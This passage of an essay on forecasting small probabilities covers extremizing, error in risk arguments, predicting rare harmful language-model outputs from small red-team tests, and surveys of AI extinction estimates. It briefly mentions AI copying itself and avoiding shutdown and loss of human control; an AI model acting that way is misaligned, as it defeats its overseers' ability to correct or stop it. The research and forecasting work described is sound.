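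Sevilla tested extremizing on 899 Metaculus questions. Extremizing away from 50 percent gave an average log score of 0.351. Extremizing away from 36 percent, the share of those questions that resolved "yes", gave a better score of 0.340, but Sevilla notes that nobody would have known that share in advance.

The choice of reference point matters far more for rare events. If the base rate and the average forecast are both 0.1 percent, extremizing away from the base rate leaves the forecast unchanged, but extremizing away from 50 percent with a slope of 1.73 lowers it to about 1 in 157,000.

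Ordinary scores hardly constrain the slope at such low probabilities. Alur and colleagues used a slope of 1.73 for their AI forecasting system, then found that 2.27 would have given a modestly better average Brier score. The steeper slope would turn 0.1 percent into 1 in 6.4 million, about a fortieth of the probability that 1.73 gives. Most of the improvement from their correction came from forecasts between 20 and 40 percent and between 60 and 80 percent.

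### Extending the line to 0.1 percent

Much smaller differences in slope also matter if an analyst extends the line far enough. For example, two forecasters might both have *a* = 0, but one is slightly overconfident and needs a slope of 0.9, while the other is slightly underconfident and needs 1.1. The last column of the table shows a third forecaster, whose errors don't follow a line in log odds.

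| Stated | Slope 0.9 | Slope 1.1 | 1% chance of a wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 28% | 30.2% |
| 10% | 12% | 8.2% | 10.4% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.63% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.20% | 0.050% | 0.60% |
| 0.01% | 0.025% | 0.0040% | 0.51% |

The corrected forecasts for the first two differ by a factor of about 1.5 at a stated 10 percent and by a factor of four at 0.1 percent. Each further tenfold drop in the stated probability multiplies the ratio by about 1.6.

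A forecasting record gives only a rough estimate of the slope. With 1,000 independent forecasts spread evenly between 5 and 95 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.14 either way for a forecaster whose true slope is 1. Even if we knew that the line was straight and that *a* was zero, the true probability behind a stated 0.1 percent could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.26 percent.

Some evidence also suggests that the line bends. In the 1977 experiments, a straight line in log odds through the error rates at stated odds of 100 to 1 and 10,000 to 1 gives a rate of about 6 percent when extended to a million to one. The actual rate was 10 percent, even though that group included answers given at still longer odds. A few popular misconceptions could account for the difference.

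### A different curve that fits the same record

The third forecaster in the table usually understands the situation and gives accurate probabilities. But 1 percent of the time their whole picture is wrong, perhaps because they have misunderstood who controls an army or how a machine works, and the event then has an even chance of happening. If they say *p*, the true frequency is

0.99*p* + 0.01 × 0.5

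The second term adds half a percentage point to every forecast. This hardly matters at 10 percent, but it means that events forecast at 0.1 percent happen six times as often as stated. For still smaller forecasts, the corrected value approaches 0.5 percent.

An ordinary record can't reveal this floor. It would take about 35,000 independent forecasts of 10 percent to distinguish a true rate of 10.4 percent from 10 percent, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and 80 percent power. Forecasts spread evenly between 5 and 95 percent would be less informative, so it would take about 97,000 of them. The Good Judgment Project collected half a million forecasts, but they covered only 344 questions.

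A record that reaches down to 1 percent doesn't show which curve is right either. At 1 percent, the line with a slope of 0.9 gives 1.57 percent and the curve with the floor gives 1.49 percent, and telling them apart would take about 130,000 forecasts. Yet the two curves differ threefold at 0.1 percent and twentyfold at 0.01 percent.

Testing the small probabilities directly would be much easier. About 700 independent forecasts of 0.1 percent would be enough to tell this forecaster from a perfectly calibrated one, and about 1,500 would be enough to tell the two curves apart. But it is difficult to find that many comparable forecasts with known outcomes.

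The size of the floor depends on how likely the event is when the forecaster has misunderstood the situation. If that chance is 10 percent instead of 50, events forecast at 0.1 percent happen about 0.2 percent of the time, roughly the same as with a slope of 0.9. Forecasts of 10 percent would then be exactly right on average, so even a very large sample of them would not reveal the problem. If the chance is only 1 percent, events forecast at 0.1 percent happen about 0.11 percent of the time, and the floor hardly matters.

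### The chance that the argument is flawed

The same problem arises with calculated risks. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a scientific report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

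In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The reader's probability of catastrophe should then be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

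Serious flaws probably occur in more than one in a thousand risk reports. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff make errors in 1 to 2 percent of drug doses, despite having strong reasons to be careful. Neither figure comes from risk reports, so both are only rough guides. Physicists also make serious mistakes. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the bomb's designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7.

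Ord and colleagues' main example is particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, some people feared that it might produce "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the whole Earth into another form of matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars. One analysis put the risk at less than two in a billion per year of operation. If each of the about 30 steps in its argument had a one in 10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3 percent chance that the argument was flawed.

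After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety case. The Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed, because nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. But after allowing for this, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. Finding a serious flaw didn't lead to a higher estimate, so a flawed argument for safety isn't strong evidence of danger.

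The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider was black holes. Ord and colleagues asked what would keep expected deaths below 1,000, given a population of 6.5 billion. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument, though they admitted that nobody has much idea what that second probability should be.

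The main weakness of their method is that the formula depends on a number it can't supply, which is roughly the probability someone would give to the disaster if they had never seen the safety argument. A person who starts at one in a million should add only one in ten billion to the report's figure, but a person who starts at 1 percent should add one in a million. Estimating this starting probability brings back all the problems of judging small probabilities.

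Still, the formula is useful for testing claims of extremely small probabilities. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a black hole risk below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. If the argument for that figure had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the formula's second term would be negligible only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were well below 10⁻³⁶. Nobody has grounds for that much confidence about what happens if their understanding of physics is wrong.

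Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that doubt about an argument could lower a probability as well as raise it. When the stated figure is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. They add that independent arguments can reduce the chance of error, though not eliminate it. The black hole report gave three arguments: that black holes would evaporate, that they would lose their electric charge only if they could also evaporate, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars. The second and third matter only if the earlier ones fail.

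Another objection is that the method would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the risks cancel out. The argument is also limited for lotteries. Someone may be wrong about how a draw works, but that doesn't give their ticket a 1 percent chance of winning, because the error would be as likely to favor any other ticket. The floor is therefore low when an error would favor no particular outcome, and much higher when it would remove the only reason for thinking the event unlikely.

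*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the complaint that such numbers are only rough judgments by noting that doing nothing is also a choice, so people who must decide have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities. This is a good reason to guess, but it doesn't make the guess more accurate. An analyst could at least report the results for several values of P(X | not A) instead of one.

Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

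### Predicting rare outputs from smaller tests

Extrapolation works better when researchers can measure how a probability changes as they approach the tail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) aims to predict harmful answers that a language model might give only once in many thousands of requests. A company may test a model on a few hundred or a few thousand requests, while the public sends billions a day.

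Jones and colleagues measured each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to it. An ordinary test records only whether the request produced such an answer. They could usually calculate the elicitation probability from the probabilities the model assigns to its next words, or estimate it by sampling many answers. Two requests that both fail to produce a harmful answer in a single try may have different elicitation probabilities, such as one in a thousand and one in a million.

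They then looked at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of requests. Using extreme value theory, they assumed that a straight line relates the logarithm of the number of requests to the score

−ln(−ln *p*)

where *p* is the elicitation probability of the most dangerous request expected among that many. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it.

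Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has one in a thousand. The logarithm of the probability has halved, and if the straight-line trend continues, it halves again with each further tenfold increase in requests. The highest elicitation probability would then be about 3 percent among 10,000 requests and 18 percent among 100,000.

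Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If these figures cover the same predictions, the 28 percent that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a typical factor of at least 3,000. The method did better with larger tests, and 86 percent of predictions were within a factor of ten when it used 900 requests to predict the result for 90,000.

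The shape of the curve mattered a great deal here too. Jones and colleagues compared a line fitted to the ten highest test results with a log-normal distribution fitted to all of them. They used both to predict how often a request's elicitation probability would pass a given threshold when none, or almost none, had passed it in the test. The line's predictions were off by an average factor of 6 or 7, and the log-normal's by an average factor of between 2,000 and 11,000.

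The method has been tested only on sets of requests up to about a thousand times larger than the original. Jones and colleagues expect it to work for billions of requests but have not checked because the experiment would cost too much. They also assumed that later requests would resemble the test requests, which may not be true if people learn which tricks work.

Jones and colleagues could measure a probability for each request by putting it to the model hundreds of times. A forecaster's question about a war or an election has only one outcome, which can't show whether "10 percent" should have been 12. Hundreds of such questions give an average error at 10 percent, but not the individual errors needed to estimate a tail.

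The forecasts also concern different kinds of events, whereas the most dangerous request in 100,000 comes from the same source as the most dangerous in 1,000, and the larger sample goes further into the tail. A forecaster who gives an election outcome 10 percent may be wrong because they gave a poll too much weight. If they give nuclear war 0.1 percent, they may be wrong because they never thought of the accident that starts it. Data from more elections would give a better estimate of the first error but no information about the second.

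Simulated worlds are a partial exception, because researchers can run a city in Micropolis thousands of times and measure the error in each forecast. They could then plot how the errors change as the probability falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, instead of assuming a straight line. For real catastrophes, Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether the risk model correctly predicts smaller, more common disasters. Someone who estimates the chance of a pandemic that kills a billion people could use the same model to predict how often outbreaks kill a thousand or a million. Poor predictions for those would count against the model, but good ones would support its estimate for the largest pandemic only if the same causes operate at every size.

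## How small are estimates of AI extinction, and how have their authors' AI forecasts fared?

Nobody can test forecasts of human extinction against a series of smaller, similar events. But many people who have estimated the chance of human extinction from AI have also forecast AI progress, and the outcomes of some of those forecasts are now known.

The best-known estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *International Journal of Forecasting*) reports the results. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some on AI and the rest on other threats to humanity. Over four stages, they first forecast alone and then worked in teams, where superforecasters and experts could try to persuade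 each other.

The organizers couldn't wait until 2100 to score the forecasts, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The organizers offered bonuses for accurate predictions and persuasive arguments.

### The tournament's estimates

Participants gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the population below 5,000, by three dates. The table shows the medians.

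| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI was about eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times for 2030. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the Forecasting Research Institute reported medians of 1 percent for superforecasters and 6 percent for all the experts.

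Individual estimates varied enormously around the medians. Seven people put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at exactly zero. Among the other experts and superforecasters, the middle 90 percent of answers ran from about one in a million to 37 percent, a range of more than five powers of ten. The highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Most of the 29 AI experts who answered gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty for 2100, but their answers for 2030 covered about ten powers of ten.

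Participants also estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters' median was 2.13 percent by 2100, almost six times their figure for extinction. Their median for 2030 was 0.01 percent, a hundred times their figure for extinction by then.

In Rose Hadshar and the institute's summary of the teams' reasons, a common argument for a low extinction estimate was that killing all but 5,000 people would be extremely difficult, because so many live on small islands, in jungle villages or in deserts. This argument gives no reason to doubt that AI could take control or kill billions. Participants also disagreed about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time.

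A survey after the tournament shows how much that second disagreement mattered. The superforecasters who responded had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at a median of 0.225 percent. Their median rose to 1 percent when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labor, would exist by 2070. Under the same assumption, the median for the 20 or so experts who responded rose from 2 to 6 percent.

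The two groups differed in more than their expertise. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that pays unusual attention to AI risk, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. The background material also listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5 percent, which may have anchored people's answers. (In the public survey that accompanied the tournament, the format of the question and its examples mattered far more than that.)

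People with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of extinction. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this score, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088 percent. But the score measures how well someone knows other people's opinions. Superforecasters beat the experts on it only because they were better at predicting one another, and many of them had discussed forecasts together for years.

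### Eight weeks of argument

Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group in April and May 2023, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 domain experts who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

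A worried group and a skeptical group forecast existential catastrophe, which the study defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a tiny world economy. The worried group's median for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't show how far apart experts and superforecasters are in general.

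Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, with median probabilities of 88 percent for the worried group and 90 percent for the skeptics. Much of the gap between them concerned timing and how bad an outcome had to be to count. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Their estimates were closer for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The worried group gave these a 40 percent chance and the skeptics 30 percent.

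Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring the two sides' views closer. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

### Newer estimates and what they measure

Few of the newer surveys ask about extinction alone. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that their median estimate was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent. The question had no deadline, and someone who expected humanity to survive under permanent AI control could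 reasonably have given a high figure.

Kestin and Soares asked people at a Harvard talk on the dangers of AI a similar question, but asked them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer was between 40 and 60 percent before the talk and between 60 and 80 percent after it. People who choose to attend such a talk aren't typical, and Soares was the speaker.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel that regularly collects forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of people die within five years. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050.

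Those estimates depend heavily on how quickly AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the experts' median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 is 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. The median rises to 10 percent if AI can by then match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

Other surveys define "catastrophe" much more loosely. In Noetel (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk from AI and put the chance of a catastrophe above 10 percent for 18 of them. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), a million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as a catastrophe, whereas the death of a tenth of humanity would mean about 800 times as many deaths.

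The table compares the main estimates. Its second row comes from a February 2026 survey of people at a meeting on existential risk.

| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| 59 people at a meeting on existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| Worried group, 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse | 2100 | 20% |
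| Skeptics, 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse | 2100 | 0.12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | More than 10% of people die | 2050 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |

Individual researchers have given much higher figures. *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, 2026) reports one such estimate from September. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites two more. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at about 50 percent, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

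Some warnings concern loss of control and include no number. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). By contrast, the philosopher David Thorstad in 2021 put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 0.00002 percent, or one in five million. At least a tenth of the tournament's superforecasters gave even lower figures for extinction by 2100.

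### The tournament's AI forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of them were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares how much probability each group had assigned to the actual results.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
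|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI progressed faster than both groups expected, but the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the olympiad in July 2025, less than three years after the tournament ended.

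If the four results were independent, their joint probability would be about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 under the experts', which favors the experts by a factor of about 65. But all four results depended on how quickly AI models improved, so anyone who misjudged that would probably be wrong about all of them. Individually, each result favors the experts by a factor of only two to four. A few surprises are also too little evidence to tell whether either group's 2 percent forecasts are calibrated.

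### Other questions and overall accuracy

The superforecasters did better than the experts on climate technology, though both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

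Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

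The institute also checked whether more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A modest relationship could have gone undetected, because chance alone could easily produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction among about 169 people, and 38 questions measure each person's skill only roughly. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

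### Forecasts by people who expect fast progress

Around the beginning of 2025, another group with very different beliefs forecast AI progress for that year. It had 421 people, mostly followers of the website AI Digest. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10 percent chance that AI able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction.

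Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts were fairly good. Forecasters expected a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, and the best model got 40.7 percent. On a test of fixing real software bugs, they expected 88 percent and the result was 80.9 percent. They underestimated performance on cybersecurity tasks, expecting 62 percent when the result was 82 percent. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, and it reached $30.4 billion.

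These forecasts were easier than the tournament's because they looked only one year ahead and some people made theirs after seeing strong results from a new model. Within the group, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

### Forecasts and progress in 2026

LEAP's forecasts are more recent, and AI progress has already exceeded some of them. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked in August and September 2025 whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems that each carried a $1 million prize. The median expert gave this a 10 percent chance by 2027 and 20 percent by 2030, and superforecasters gave similar figures. As Mowshowitz reported, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, in November 2026.

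The panel's low figures partly reflected the prize's rules. A solution must have been published for at least two years before the prize can be awarded, and many of the more doubtful forecasters said this made a "yes" by 2027 or even 2030 almost impossible. Others argued that current AI couldn't produce the new ideas such problems need. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much stronger evidence against their argument than against the one about timing.

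In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the length of the longest software task AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The evaluation group METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

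Superforecasters have also changed their minds about AI more generally. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed, while the experts gave 9 percent. That question is still open. But in the 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the superforecasters' median date for it is 2047, three years earlier than the experts'.

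The post-tournament survey allows a rough estimate of how this change might affect their extinction forecasts. An 80 percent chance of AGI this century, with even odds that it comes by 2047 if it comes at all this century, gives a 40 percent chance by 2047. Multiplying this by the 1 percent extinction risk that superforecasters gave if AGI arrived by 2070 yields a risk of at least 0.4 percent. The same respondents had given 0.225 percent without assuming that AGI would arrive by 2070. The two surveys involved different people and different definitions of AGI, and the calculation assumes that superforecasters consider AGI no more dangerous than they did in 2022.

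## Can a good everyday record support an AI extinction estimate below one percent?

The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent. Much of that estimate's credibility comes from their record on other questions, so relying on it means assuming that accuracy about elections, wars and prices carries over to an unprecedented event with a very small probability.

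There is a serious case that it can, because people who forecast well tend to keep forecasting well. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied a tournament in which 547 people answered questions from a pool of 398 about world events. The correlation between people's accuracy on the first half of their questions to resolve and their accuracy on the second half was 0.54 or 0.60, depending on the accuracy measure. In an earlier season, once about 20 questions had resolved, past performance predicted later accuracy better than intelligence tests and other personal measures did.

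These questions covered many subjects, so the skill probably goes beyond knowledge of any one subject. Good forecasters tend to start from base rates, revise their views often and are wary of vivid stories. Those habits seem well suited to AI extinction, which has little data and many frightening scenarios. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) note in *Reciprocal Scoring* that superforecasters were also surprisingly well calibrated when they predicted the outcomes of simulated social systems.

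Anyone who rejects the superforecasters' estimate still needs another source for a probability, and no rival group has a clearly better record. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament did better on questions about AI progress, but experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions.

### Two hypotheses about one forecaster

Suppose a forecaster with an excellent record on ordinary questions puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.1 percent. One hypothesis is that the forecaster is calibrated on all questions, so events they put at 0.1 percent happen 0.1 percent of the time. The other is that they are calibrated on ordinary questions, but events they put at 0.1 percent happen 2 percent of the time.

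If the record contains only questions with chances between 10 and 90 percent, both hypotheses predict it equally well, and ten thousand more such questions would not change the odds between them. The tournaments that identified the superforecasters came close to producing such a record, because the organizers avoided very likely and very unlikely events. Some forecasts did approach zero as deadlines neared, but there were too few separate questions to test a rate of 0.1 percent.

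Suppose the forecaster has also given 0.1 percent to fifty independent events, and none of them happened. The chance of this is 0.999⁵⁰, or 95 percent, under the first hypothesis and 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 percent, under the second. The clean record therefore favors the first by only 2.6 to 1. If one of the events had happened, it would have been much stronger evidence for the second hypothesis, under which each event is twenty times as likely.

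The table shows what probability a reader should give to the next event that the forecaster rates at 0.1 percent.

| Reader's initial confidence that the forecaster is calibrated everywhere | With no 0.1% forecasts to check | After 50 with no event | After 150 with no event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 0.74% |
| 50% | 1.05% | 0.63% | 0.20% |
| 90% | 0.29% | 0.18% | 0.11% |

After fifty forecasts, most of the difference between the rows still comes from what the reader believed at the start.

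Defenders of the low estimates can reply that the reader should start near the bottom row. If the same habits produce good forecasts at 20 percent and at 0.1 percent, someone who shows those habits at 20 percent is more likely to also be calibrated at 0.1 percent. This is a good reply, and the everyday record has some value because it rules out people who are careless about everything. But the record can't distinguish people who are careful everywhere from people who are careful only where feedback has taught them to be.

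Skill at everyday forecasting may not carry over to probabilities this small. Forecasters learn from quick feedback, and they get almost none on events this rare. The tournaments also selected superforecasters by Brier score, which hardly penalizes a tenfold error at 0.1 percent. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledge that a century of research has shown how hard it is to transfer training between subjects, even ones that differ only superficially.

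Researchers could test the reply directly by ranking people by their accuracy on ordinary questions, then asking them about a large set of rare events to see whether the top-ranked people are also the best calibrated there. An error as large as the one in this example would be fairly easy to find. Suppose a forecaster gives about 150 independent events a 0.1 percent chance each, and fails the test if two or more of them happen. If the true rate were 2 percent, the test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the error. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed giving forecasters practice with probabilities below 1 percent in simulated worlds, and this practice could also serve as such a test.

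In 2022 Tetlock, Lu and Mellers wrote in *False Dichotomy Alert* that nobody had tested whether superforecasting methods work for tail risks, and that there were sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit to fall toward zero as events become rarer. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that there was little or no research on whether people are accurate at low probabilities.

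### From everyday rarities to extinction

That test covers only ordinary rare events, such as a surprise resignation or a freak storm. Even a perfect score would not rule out a third hypothesis, that the forecaster is calibrated on rare events in general but badly wrong about AI.

One difference is the time span. The questions in Himmelstein and colleagues' second season stayed open for 87 days on average, whereas in 2022 the year 2100 was 78 years away, more than 300 times as long. Evidence from forecasts over decades, such as the 25-year forecasts Tetlock collected, is thin and mixed.

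Skilled forecasters also seem to make unusually large mistakes about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and the actual results fell far into the upper tails of their forecasts. These forecasters were judging familiar tests only a year or so ahead. Their errors weaken the claim that their general forecasting habits work equally well on AI, though misjudging the speed of progress doesn't prove that they misjudged the danger.

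Forecasters also have no set of comparable cases to start from when they estimate the chance of human extinction from AI. A superforecaster who estimates the chance of a coup can look up how often coups happen. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider the events people have compared to AI extinction, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. They argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

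Estimates of AI extinction risk lack the kind of evidence that supports estimates of asteroid risk. No asteroid has hit the Earth with catastrophic force in recorded history, but astronomers have data on thousands of small impacts and can work out how frequency falls as size increases. Physics and data from nuclear tests indicate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. A forecaster can use this evidence to defend a very small probability without citing their own record.

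For AI, the available history is much too short to replace such a model. Spread evenly over 78 years, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is an annual risk of about 1 in 20,000. By the rule of three, we would have to survive roughly 60,000 years with comparably advanced AI to rule out a higher rate.

Finally, if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, so a forecaster who said zero would never receive the infinite penalty that the log score imposes. If humanity survives until 2100, that will be only weak evidence about who was right, favoring the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent over the AI experts' 3 percent by a factor of 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03.

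### Should governments ignore the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that estimates of extinction risk from AI are far too unreliable to guide policy. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic with past cases, a reliable theory or a personal record, but that none of these works for AI extinction. To show why a record fails, they imagine a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections and announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe this forecaster, because the two subjects have too little in common.

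This is a fair objection to relying on a record alone. But the superforecasters also gave reasons, such as the difficulty of killing people on remote islands, which readers can judge for themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor read those reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

They also argue that you can't tell from a record whether someone exaggerates small risks. In their thought experiment, forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G knows them too, but never forecasts below 1 percent. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before F reliably had the better log score, and a trillion before F reliably had the better Brier score.

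Those numbers are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions, so luck on the ordinary ones outweighs the small difference between F and G. If both answered the same questions, their scores on everything above 1 percent would cancel out. By a rough calculation, about 100,000 shared questions would then give F a 95 percent chance of beating G under either score, and only about 1,000 of those would concern events below 1 percent. We can therefore detect exaggeration of small risks when there are a thousand similar events to ask about, but AI extinction is a single event.

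Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. They argue that people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the log score encourages unsure forecasters to choose a number toward the top of their range, because it penalizes underestimates so heavily. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because choosing such a number isn't necessarily exaggerating. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 1 percent gets the best expected score by saying about 0.5 percent, which is also the right number for that person to use in a decision.

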